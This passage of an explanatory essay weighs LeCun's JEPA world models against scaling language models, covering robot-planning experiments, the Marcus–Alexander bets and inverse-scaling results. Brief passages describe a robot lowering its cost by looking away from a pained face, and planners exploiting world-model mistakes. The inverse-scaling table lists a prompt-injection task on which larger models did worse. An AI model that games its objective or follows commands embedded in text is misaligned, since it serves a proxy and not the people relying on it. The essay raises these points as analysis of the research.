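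Internet video shows what happens but doesn't record the commands that caused it. So the team froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video, along with the recorded positions of the arm's gripper. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC. The videos included failed attempts, and the team gave the model no labels showing which attempts had succeeded.

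They then ran the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, specifying each goal with a photograph. The planner generated possible movements, predicted the representation each would lead to, and chose movements whose predicted representation was close to that of the photograph. After each movement, the system observed the scene again and replanned.

The team compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, which learns to imitate recorded robot movements, and Cosmos, a video generator the team adapted for robot planning. Each laboratory ran ten trials per task.

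| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | 60% | – |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | 70% | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
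| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

The comparison with Octo is impressive because Octo had trained on over a million recorded robot attempts before the team tuned it on the same collection of arm videos. V-JEPA 2-AC used about 23,000 attempts and relied instead on a million hours of ordinary video. The comparison is good evidence for LeCun's view that a machine can learn most of what it needs by watching.

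The comparison with Cosmos is harder to interpret. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement from rounds of 80 candidates, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with rounds of 800. That makes V-JEPA 2-AC about 150 times faster per candidate, an important advantage for controlling a robot. But Cosmos had a tenth as many candidates, so its failures do not show that its predictions were worse.

The tasks were also easier than they sound. For picking up and placing, the team supplied photographs of the intermediate stages, first with the object in the gripper and then with it near its destination. LeCun's design requires the machine to find such stages itself. The team also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. The percentages are rough because there were so few trials. The arms placed the box in 13 of 20 trials but grasped it in only 5 of 20 when grasping was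 the whole task, which is odd because placing a box requires grasping it first.

### A smaller model that learns from scratch

V-JEPA 2-AC needed a huge encoder that Meta had trained beforehand. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), again including LeCun, trained the encoder and the predictor together from raw video. The loss has two terms, the prediction error and SIGReg, and developers have to tune only one number, the weight on SIGReg. PLDM, an earlier method of this kind, had six such numbers. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours.

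They tested it in four simulated environments. In Push-T, where an agent has to push a T-shaped block into a target position, LeWorldModel's success rate was 18 per cent higher than PLDM's. It also beat DINO-WM, which relies on an encoder that others trained on some 124 million images. DINO-WM did slightly better on a task with a robot arm and a cube. But LeWorldModel planned in under a second, 48 times faster than DINO-WM, because it represents each frame with far fewer numbers.

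It did worst in the simplest environment, where an agent walks between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg is the cause, because it forces the encoder to spread its points evenly over a space with many more dimensions than the two needed to describe the agent's position. This fits Das and Chaudhari's complaint that the Gaussian target is too strict.

The model's measured surprise was also higher when an object teleported than when it changed colour, a first sign that it had learned something about physics. The tasks were all short, though, and LeCun's collaborators still list long-term planning with a stack of world models as future work, four years after he proposed the stack.

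### AMI Labs

LeCun founded AMI Labs after he left Meta in November 2025. The company raised $1.03 billion in its first round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* in Financial Express. The investors include Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive, said AMI would begin with fundamental research and was not the kind of startup that releases a product in three months.

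AMI wants to build systems that understand the world, have lasting memory, can reason and plan, and are safe and controllable. According to *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* in The News International, it hopes to work with manufacturers, robotics firms and biomedical companies, and eventually to develop a "universal world model". LeCun gave no date for the first one. AMI has partnered with Nabla, a French digital health company, and plans to release code openly.

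Neither outlet reports a finished product. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarises a September 2026 article from the technology site TechCrunch on how much AMI and similar companies keep secret. AMI's funding shows that investors take LeCun seriously, but the experiments described above came from Meta and university researchers, so they are a better guide to whether he is right.

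### Whether the design would make fewer errors

JEPA does not address every error that LeCun complains about. It doesn't generate text, so it can't invent a court case or cite a real one. To get V-JEPA 2 to answer questions about videos, Assran and colleagues connected its encoder to a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The combination did very well for its size, scoring 84 per cent on the PerceptionTest benchmark. But the language model still produced its answers one token at a time, and nothing in JEPA prevents the model from making things up.

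LeCun wants systems to plan their answers before putting them into words, which might make them fabricate less. But a medical assistant built this way would need a cost function that penalizes false statements, and a world model trained on video does not provide one.

#### Predictions that drift

LeCun's argument about compounding errors also counts against his own design in physical tasks. A world model that plans several movements ahead uses each prediction as the input for the next, so it is autoregressive, like the models he criticises. Assran and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions become less accurate the further ahead it predicts, and Maes and colleagues report the same problem with LeWorldModel. Planning further ahead also means searching through more plans. With 10 possible movements per step, there are 100 two-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans.

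Replanning helps a lot. In one test, the correct movement was about 10 centimetres, but V-JEPA 2-AC gave its best score to a movement of about 5. If the arm had carried out a long plan blindly, errors like that could have added up. Instead it moved, took another picture and planned the rest of the distance from its new position. In simple reaching tests, the arm always ended within 4 centimetres of the goal.

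Replanning gives a system an advantage over a language model that writes a long answer with no feedback. It gives little advantage over a model that runs its program after every change and reads the error messages, because both systems then correct themselves from fresh evidence. Replanning also works only if the mistake is reversible, so a robot can correct a gripper that has drifted off course but cannot undo a wine spill.

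LeCun's other reply is to stack world models so that the upper levels make fewer and coarser predictions. If a commute takes five predictions at the top level instead of five thousand, errors have fewer chances to build up. The reasoning is sensible, but nobody has shown that such a stack works at scale. In the comparison with Cosmos, V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one movement ahead.

The predictors in V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel have no input z, so they produce a single future for each sequence of movements. LeWorldModel's loss is the squared distance between representations. When two outcomes are equally likely, predicting their average minimises this loss. For a car at a fork in the road, that average could be a point on the verge between the two roads. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a version of JEPA that can represent several futures, but its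 developers had tested it only in theory and on toy problems.

#### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner picks whichever plan has the lowest predicted cost. Suppose a world model is right about 799 possible movements but wrongly predicts that one other will take the cup straight through the side of a box. If that looks like the quickest route, the planner will choose it. A better search is more likely to find such a mistake, so a small average error on test videos is a poor guide to how the planner will behave.

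*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion mathematically. It proves a limit on how much a planner can lose by using its JEPA's predictions instead of the true outcomes. The limit is proportional to the square root of the prediction error for the action the model predicts worst. Cutting that error to a quarter only halves the limit, and improving the predictions for other actions does not lower it.

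As a precaution, Assran and colleagues restricted each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were unusual in the training data. LeCun suggests two more precautions in his paper. The planner could prefer plans whose predicted cost varies little between possible futures, and the machine could explore situations in which its predictions are poor so that it learns from them. Both depend on the machine having some measure of its own uncertainty, so the first would fail if the model were confident in a wrong prediction.

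#### Who writes the cost

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that someone has to specify the cost module. The machine will do whatever lowers the cost, so a bad specification will produce bad behaviour even if every prediction is correct.

The experiments mostly avoid this problem. Their planners minimize the distance between a predicted representation and that of a goal photograph, which is good enough for moving a cup. But a planner that compares only the end result with the photograph doesn't account for whether the arm hits someone's hand on the way.

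LeCun also suggests more ambitious costs, which could make a robot find people's company and praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. It's hard to see how a programmer would define pain in terms of a learned representation, and the definition might fail. For example, if the cost rises when the robot sees a pained face, the robot could lower it by looking away instead of helping the person.

LeCun replies that stating an objective is simpler than programming a behaviour, and more robust because the machine can adapt when conditions change. He also wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that learning cannot change the machine's basic drives, and he would limit the configurator's power over this cost because it would include safety guardrails. Immutability prevents that kind of change, but it also preserves a badly chosen cost, and it does not apply to the critic, which learns. *LeWAM*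 (2026), a paper on using JEPAs to control robots, states that physical deployment requires independent safety mechanisms.

Companies that train language models have a similar problem when they decide which answers to reward, so this objection does not make LeCun's design worse than the current approach. But it means that a better world model would not fix a whole class of errors.

#### Video generators as rivals

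Other developers also want world models, but build them as video generators. These predict what the camera will see after an action, so a person can watch the prediction and notice errors. Developers already use them to simulate games such as Minecraft and to test robot control software. Video generators also do not need a regulariser to stop their targets from collapsing, because the targets are real videos.

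LeCun replies with his objection to predicting pixels and adds that a planner does not need the detail. Pascale Fung, AMI's chief research and innovation officer, makes a similar argument. Leiphone's report on her appearance at a machine learning conference in July 2026, *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, highlighted the claim that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models.

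Some evidence supports them. *From Generation to Simulation* cites a study that attributes JEPA's success in physical planning to the combination of taking actions as input and predicting representations rather than pixels. Another study in the survey examined the representations inside several video models and found that training on prediction made them more useful for choosing actions, while training on image reconstruction did not. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, says it remains unclear whether video generators reliably capture physical laws, however realistic their output looks.

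An encoder that leaves out detail may drop something that matters. When Maes and colleagues converted LeWorldModel's predictions back into pictures, the overall scene was right, but the exact angle of the robot's gripper was sometimes lost. A planner using these predictions could choose a grasp that slips. LeCun suggests training the network to predict a few quantities known to be important, such as the gripper's angle. This would help as long as someone knows in advance which quantities matter.

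## The critics: more scale and training, or explicit symbols

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet* (2022) that each new language model had fixed most of the mistakes critics found in the one before, and he expected the pattern to continue. If he is right, removing the errors doesn't require a new architecture. The critic he had in mind was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who agrees with LeCun that the errors will persist. Unlike LeCun, Marcus wants developers to fix them by combining neural networks with explicit symbols.

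### Lists of failures that the next model cleared

In January 2020, Marcus published a set of simple prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had completed badly. It wrote that one trophy plus two trophies made five, and that someone who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

Alexander later gave nine of these prompts to an improved version of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. By then Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis had published a second list of failures, from the original GPT-3. In one, a thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it, and GPT-3 adds, "You are now dead." Alexander tried six of these on the improved version and gave it 4.5 out of 6. It lost half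 a mark over a lawyer who goes to court in a bathing suit, and a full mark for writing that a friend who already has a top "will like a bottom".

In 2023, one of Alexander's readers gave all fifteen prompts to GPT-4 and judged every answer correct.

Alexander acknowledged that fixing a program's errors does not show that it is intelligent. Someone could have made the same kind of complaint about ELIZA, a primitive chatbot that would answer "Hello" with "Hello" even in the middle of an hour-long conversation. A programmer could have fixed that fault within a year, and ELIZA would still have been nothing like intelligent. Alexander argued only that Marcus's examples did not reveal a permanent limit, because the next model kept getting them right.

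Davis noticed a flaw in Alexander's method, which Marcus reported in his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?* Alexander had retested only the questions that the old model got wrong. Suppose two versions of a model each answer any question correctly half the time. Out of 100 questions, the old version fails about 50, and the new version will get about 25 of those right. That looks like progress, but the tester never sees the roughly 25 questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. When Davis compared the two versions of GPT-3 on the full set of questions, he found fewer absurd answers but also some backsliding, and much less improvement than Alexander's six prompts had suggested.

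This flaw can't explain GPT-4's result, because a model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would get all fifteen right about once in 33,000 attempts.

Alexander called the improved GPT-3 bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on people's ratings of its answers. The gain on the second list may therefore have come largely from this tuning rather than from size. That weakens the argument that size alone solves the problem, but it makes little difference to LeCun's claim, which covers tuning as well as scale.

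### How far Alexander expects scaling to go

Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4, if it was basically the same architecture with more data. Alexander declined because he agreed that they would.

They disagreed mainly about where the improvement would stop. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. The human brain has 100 trillion, by an estimate Alexander called "irresponsible". If GPT-2 could solve 20 per cent of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40 per cent, he asked, why shouldn't some later model solve all of them?

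Two scores can't settle that. If the gains stay the same size, the next three scores will be 60, 80 and 100. If each gain is half the size of the last, they will be 50, 55 and 57.5, and later scores will stay below 60. The same uncertainty also weakens Marcus's case, because a model that fails today but improves with size is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

Marcus argues that the systems lack a model of how the world works, and that training them on more text makes this harder to notice without fixing it. Alexander doubts that world-modelling is a separate ability. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with GPT-3's 63 per cent. Nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she was missing a part of the brain. He suspects that people's logical reasoning is built out of pattern-matching and becomes reliable only with enough brainpower, practice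 and concentration. This is only one child, but her result shows that we can't tell from a bad score whether an ability is absent or immature.

He also attached probabilities to his views:

| Alexander's forecast, June 2022 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% |
| The first system most people accept as artificial general intelligence descends from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% |
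| It does so without people deliberately adding symbolic systems of Marcus's kind | 66% |
| It does so without any further paradigm shift | 40% |

The last figure is surprisingly low, given Alexander's reputation as a defender of scaling. He thought it more likely than not that something beyond scaling would be needed, so he differs from LeCun mainly in how confident he is.

### A bet about five pictures

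Alexander also made a bet about images. In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was bad at compositionality, or combining the parts of a scene in the way the prompt describes. Asked for a picture of an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A reader called Vitor replied that they arose because DALL-E 2 lacked an internal world model, and that solving them was "AI-complete", roughly as hard as building a general AI.

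They bet $100 on terms that Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. They would give five prompts to the best image generator available on 1 June 2025 and have it make ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

These terms were generous to the machine. A generator that drew a scene correctly only 7 per cent of the time would have about an even chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten tries (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). With a success rate of 20 per cent, it would have an 89 per cent chance.

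Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had tried the prompts on several newer generators and scored Google's Imagen at three out of five. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a hat.

Alexander's commenters objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of a cat in a top hat. They split five to five on the llama with a bell on its tail, because the bell looked like a globe on the animal's rump. None thought the robot looked like a farmer. In a separate comparison, twenty raters who did not know which generator had made each picture slightly preferred DALL-E 2's farmers to Imagen's. Alexander withdrew his claim.

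Surge's team tried again in January 2024, when DALL-E 3 got two prompts right. In December, Alexander scored Imagen 3 at three, and *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave it four. Either score would have won the bet, but Alexander could not reach Surge's founder for a ruling, so he waited. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o got all five right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

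| Scene | Imagen, Sept 2022 | DALL-E 3, Jan 2024 | Imagen 3, Dec 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child on a llama with a bell on its tail | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Woman with a raven that holds a key | No | No | No | Yes |
| Astronaut holding a fox in lipstick | No | No | No | Yes |
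| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The table uses Surge's verdicts for the first two generators and Alexander's for the others. It shows no backsliding, so Davis's objection to the text prompts applies less here. But by these scores the improvement took about two and a half years, much longer than the few months Alexander had expected. The bet also doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the generators came from different companies and differed in other ways.

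Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had changed the terms slightly, claimed victory, retracted the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander apologised in *Open Thread 390*.

GPT-4o drew the bet's five scenes, though it is not a general AI. Either Vitor's original claim that compositionality is AI-complete was wrong, or drawing these scenes did not require mastering compositionality.

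### Adam Brown's case for the current architecture

Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a research group on Google DeepMind's Gemini, made a more theoretical case for scaling in a public debate with LeCun, which the arts centre Pioneer Works released as *Do LLMs Understand?* (2025). According to The Decoder, Brown compared next-token prediction to biological evolution. Evolution favours organisms that leave more offspring, and given enough time this simple rule produced eyes and brains. He argued that reducing prediction error can likewise produce complex abilities if developers do it on a large enough scale.

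The analogy to evolution is an answer to the claim that a system trained only to predict words must be shallow, but it is less effective against LeCun. Evolution produced good eyes because animals that saw better tended to survive. Training on text rewards an ability only if it helps predict text, and LeCun argues that much of what people know about objects would not help.

Brown also had two kinds of evidence. Models had solved Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, so they could not have memorised the answers. Researchers examining the circuits inside such networks had also found pathways for doing mathematics, which nobody had programmed. The second kind is valuable because a count of right and wrong answers can't show how a model reached them. Brown called the models the first "model organism for intelligence", since researchers can freeze a network, rewind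 it and inspect each state, which they cannot do with a brain.

He saw no sign of saturation and expected more data and computing power to bring further gains.

LeCun granted that language models are useful and have superhuman knowledge in text form, but he noted that no robot can yet clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher. He and Brown were largely describing different tasks. Brown's examples come from mathematics, where LeCun later conceded that the models do very well. Those examples give little reason to expect the same progress with household chores, though the lack of a good household robot doesn't show that the current architecture could never control one.

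### Marcus's case for symbols

Marcus's main argument is that networks do well on inputs close to their training examples and badly on those further away. GPT-2 correctly gave Greek as the language of someone who grew up in Athens, but it failed with Mykonos. A system with the rule that people usually speak the language of the country they grow up in, and the fact that Mykonos is in Greece, could answer both questions equally easily. GPT-2's success seemed to depend on how often a place appeared in its training text.

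For example, suppose a very simple network with a separate output for each digit is trained to copy binary numbers, all of them even. The last digit is always 0, so the last output learns to produce 0 whatever the input. When the network later receives 1011, it returns 1010. A programmer would write "output = x", which works for every number because the variable x can stand for any of them.

Large language models are much more flexible than this network, and they can copy odd numbers. But Marcus thinks the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came mainly from more data about how people use sequences of words. On this view, a larger model handles more cases without learning the rule behind them, so its failures become harder to find but don't disappear.

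Marcus therefore wants hybrid systems, often called neurosymbolic. In 2022 he cited AI21's Jurassic-X, which combined a language model with symbolic components and reduced some errors about time. These errors arise when old text outweighs newer, more relevant text. For example, a language model might name a company's previous chief executive because most of its training text about the company mentions her. A hybrid could look up the current chief executive in a database with dated entries and use the language model only to interpret the question and phrase the answer.

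The Decoder notes that LeCun's doubts about scaling mirror arguments Marcus has made for over a decade. But in *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus complains that LeCun fought him at every step. When Marcus posted GPT-2's mistakes in 2019, LeCun replied that they were only about mathematics, which nobody had trained the model to do. Marcus answered that the real problem was the lack of a robust world model of how events unfold over time, which is much the same complaint LeCun now makes about language models.

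LeCun and Marcus still disagree about how to fix these errors. Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's idea that the mind begins as a blank slate and learns everything from experience, and he thought the idea had failed. LeCun's design starts with fixed modules and basic drives, so it isn't entirely blank, but its world model learns from data. Marcus's argument about unfamiliar examples applies to that model too. A network that learns from video could be as unreliable with an unusual scene as a language model is with an unusual question.

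LeCun also objects to building in knowledge by hand. In a 2022 conversation with Lex Fridman, he called it "basically hopeless" to write down every known fact and wait for common sense to emerge, as the long-running Cyc project had tried to do. He also pointed to speech recognition, where engineers spent about two decades designing ways to prepare sound for word recognition. A single large network, trained to turn raw sound into text, then replaced those hand-made parts.

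This history is a good argument against hand-coding perception, but a weaker one against hybrids, which leave perception to the network and use symbols for jobs such as arithmetic, where the rules are known exactly. Marcus can fairly call a language model with a code interpreter or a proof checker a hybrid, though a loose one, since the network still controls when these tools run and what input they get.

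### What a solved example proves

When a model correctly answers a question that earlier models failed, the developers may have fixed the underlying weakness, or the question may have appeared in the training data. Marcus made this point to Alexander in 2022, writing that the important question is whether the general phenomenon recurs, regardless of how models handle the specific strings he and Davis had tested.

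The fifteen prompts that GPT-4 solved had been on the internet for months or years. The reader who ran the test reworded a couple of them, and GPT-4 did just as well. Another reader pointed out that the blog posts mostly reproduced the wrong answers, so a model that copied them would have repeated the mistakes. Both points make simple memorisation less likely, but someone could still have written correct answers for the training data, which OpenAI keeps secret.

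In the same conversation with Fridman, LeCun gave the example of putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. A chatbot's correct answer to this question would now prove less than it seems to, because transcripts of the interview are online and state the answer. A better test would change the situation, for example by hanging a lamp just above the table or tying the object to the wall. If a model gets many such variations right, LeCun can't attribute its success to the interview transcripts.

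Even without contamination, fifteen questions are too few to show that a model rarely fails. If they were a random sample of all questions of their kind, a model that fails 18 per cent of them would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting all fifteen right, so a perfect score can't confidently rule out a failure rate that high. For five prompts out of five, the corresponding rate is 45 per cent. To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence, a tester would need about 300 new questions and no failures.

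#### Marcus's reply to the bet

When Alexander won, Marcus used the contamination argument again in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that GPT-4o had drawn the five pictures and was much better than DALL-E 2, but accused Alexander of proving a modest claim and then celebrating a much larger one, that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that developers can always make extra training data for a known problem without finding a general solution.

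Marcus then tried new prompts. One called for a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, all on a stage. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In its first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel. Marcus found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

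Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts about as difficult as the original five, which is the right kind of answer to the charge of contamination. He said his post had already dealt with the other objections. The post described a failure he had found himself, on a prompt for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper in its hands and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth.

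Both can be right, because Marcus's prompts were harder. If a generator draws each detail correctly 90 per cent of the time, it will get a scene with four details right about 66 per cent of the time, and one with ten details about 35 per cent. If its accuracy on each detail rises to 99 per cent, these figures rise to 96 and 90 per cent, but it will still fail on nearly two-thirds of scenes with a hundred details. This is LeCun's formula for compounding errors, with details in place of tokens. A critic who can keep adding details will find failures in any imperfect generator, even one whose error rate has fallen tenfold.

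Alexander admits that a clever person can follow a prompt of any length, given time. He suggests GPT-4o is like someone who hears the prompt once and has to keep all of it in mind. He expects the fix to be a system that plans, draws part of the picture, checks it against the prompt and continues. LeCun also wants machines that plan, so the two disagree here mostly about whether current models can be developed into ones that do.

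Some of the failures Marcus cites have little to do with length. In a training set, nearly every dog has four legs and nearly every bicycle has two wheels. If a generator can't draw a five-legged dog even with nothing else in the scene, it fails because the object is unfamiliar, as Marcus's theory predicts.

Even then, the error may come from the image generator. One of Alexander's commenters found that ChatGPT's pictures of clocks tended to show ten past ten, the time on most clocks in advertisements. He then asked the model to write code for a diagram of a watch at 3:20. The hands were still wrong, but they no longer pointed to ten past ten, and Anthropic's Claude got the same task more or less right. He concluded that the models understood the request but the image generator had trouble carrying it out. If so, the errors grouped under a label such as "compositionality" have at least two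 different causes.

#### How hard the failures are to find

If a category of error is disappearing, new examples should become harder to find. Marcus seems to accept this test. In 2022 he conceded that it might take three paragraphs to break GPT-4 instead of one, and in 2025 he wrote that counterexamples would be much harder to find once AI was truly general. By this measure, models have made real progress. In 2020 he could make GPT-2 fail by asking it to add one to two. In 2025 he opened his case against GPT-4o with a prompt that had five figures, each with an odd feature.

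In 2022, Marcus criticised image generators because they could not put a horse on an astronaut. In April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who tests models by having them draw a pelican riding a bicycle, posted an image by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The model also added a road sign that nobody had requested. A single picture, presumably posted because it was funny, is weak evidence of how often the model fails.

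Neither side has measured the failure rate properly. Alexander made progress look larger by checking whether known failures had gone away, while Marcus made it look smaller by searching until he found new ones. A fair test would use a kind of scene and a number of details fixed in advance, with hundreds of new prompts for each generation of models, kept secret until the test. Marcus would be right if the failure rate levelled off well above zero, and Alexander would be right if it kept falling for both familiar and unfamiliar objects.

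## Which errors shrink, stay or grow as models get larger

As developers enlarge their language models, the average error in predicting text falls steadily. Marcus and Alexander were arguing about particular kinds of mistake, not all of which have declined in the same way. Some got worse for several generations of models before they improved, and others depend more on how long a model spends computing an answer than on its size.

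### The arithmetic of scaling laws

The loss in pretraining is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the network gave "stove" a probability of 40 per cent and "stove" came next, the loss on that token is 0.92. At 80 per cent, the loss would be 0.22.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe how this average changes with the number of parameters, N, as a power law. With a floor added, the usual form is:

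L(N) = E + A × N^(−α)

E is the loss that remains however large the model gets, because even a perfect model couldn't predict with certainty whether a writer would choose "stove" or "hob". The second term is the part of the loss that shrinks as N grows. Researchers estimate A and α by fitting the curve to models of different sizes. To halve the second term, a developer has to multiply N by 2^(1/α).

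Suppose the floor is 1.8, the current loss is 2.2 and α is 0.1. The reducible part of the loss is then 0.4. Halving it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many parameters and brings the loss to 2.0. Halving it again takes another factor of 1,024, so a model about a million times the original size would still have a loss of 1.9. Each halving would take about 10 times as many parameters if α were 0.3, and about a million times as many if it were 0.05.

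On this formula the reducible part of the loss never quite reaches zero, but that gives LeCun little support, because the loss is an average over all text and a poor measure of any one category of error. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication, and the network gives the right answer a probability of 1 per cent. The loss on each of these tokens is 4.6, but together they add less than 0.0005 to the average, so fixing them all would hardly lower it. The network could also have become much worse at multiplication, with that probability falling from 50 per cent to 1, while improvements elsewhere lowered the average by hundreds of times as much as the multiplication errors raised it.

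A lower loss also need not mean fewer mistakes because people write fallacies and misinformation as well as sound arguments, as McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling*. A model that predicts human text well must be able to predict the fallacies and misinformation too, so training may make it better at producing them.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes, and none met the standard for a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize. The organisers tested the submissions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training computation varied by a factor of about 100,000. Some of these models were private, so contestants could not have picked examples to suit them. The winning tasks were easy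 for people, and crowdworkers agreed with the official answers at least 98 per cent of the time on each one.

In one task, the model has to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quotation ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", presumably because they had learned the familiar version better. In another task, the model has to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models answered almost at random. Many larger ones chose "dog", which suggests they could recall what a beagle is but missed the "not".

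Performance that falls as models grow can recover in still larger ones. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier task that misleads the model. In the beagle question, the easier task is to answer as if the "not" were absent. A small model can do neither task, a medium-sized one does the easier task, and a large enough one does the task it was given.

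By 2025 developers had models that think before they answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on nine of the tasks, varying how long the models thought. The last column of the table therefore shows the effect of thinking time, not model size.

| Task | What the model must do | PaLM, as size increases | 2025 models, as thinking increases |
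|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its typo | Falls, then rises | Rises |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous quotation a new ending | Falls, then rises | Rises for o3 and o4-mini; Sonnet 4 drops once it thinks at length |
| Redefine | Use a new value for π | Falls | Flat for o3 and o4-mini; rises for Sonnet 4 |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid deduction | Falls, then rises | Above 98% throughout |
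| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Falls | Rises for Sonnet 4 |
| NeQA | Notice the word "not" | Falls, then rises | Flat |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the more informative fact | Falls | Flat |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its result | Falls, then rises | Almost flat |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a problem after a misleading last example | Rises | Almost flat |
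| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Falls, then rises | – |
| Prompt Injection | Treat a command inside a text as text | Falls | – |

The deduction task had shown the steepest decline. Models had to say whether "John has no pet" follows from two premises: if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and John doesn't have a dog. Many small models scored near 100 per cent and many larger ones near zero. The right answer to every question in the set was "Yes", so a small model that tended to say "Yes" could get full marks without following the argument. The larger models made a real mistake, but the small ones were not necessarily any better at logic.

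An early version of GPT-4 was nearly perfect on these deductions but did worse than every GPT-3 model on the quotations, so greater size had not fixed that error by 2023. Prompting helped a good deal. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example in the prompt, none of PaLM's four remaining declines in performance continued up to the largest model. With step-by-step reasoning added, models of every size got nearly all the deductions right.

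The contest therefore provides little evidence of permanent errors. Its results don't show that scaling reliably fixes errors either, because PaLM's recovery was often weak. On several tasks the largest version was no better than the smallest, and on the negated questions even the best model performed near chance. But performance that falls as models grow can later improve, so neither LeCun nor his critics can safely extrapolate from a decline.

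### Errors that set in early

Researchers can also track errors in a single model as it trains. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model on 100 million words and tested its grammar at intervals. Each test compared two sentences, such as "Which paper did Jason file before he read the report?" and the ungrammatical "Which paper did Jason file the report before he read?" The model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

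Of 67 grammatical categories, the model got 34 right from early in training and another nine only later. In the other 24, it preferred the faulty sentences both early in training and at the end. Manna and colleagues suspect that some of these errors come from common word pairs. A model soon learns that "What is" and "What has" are frequent, and this can outweigh the structure of the whole sentence.

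The experiment shows that more training on the same text may not correct a model's errors, which seems to support LeCun. It does not show that a larger model trained on more text would keep them. The training text was tiny by current standards, and the model was less accurate overall than GPT-2 and even than a simple program that predicts each word from the previous four. Some of the test sentences were also odd or ambiguous.

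### Wrong answers instead of no answer

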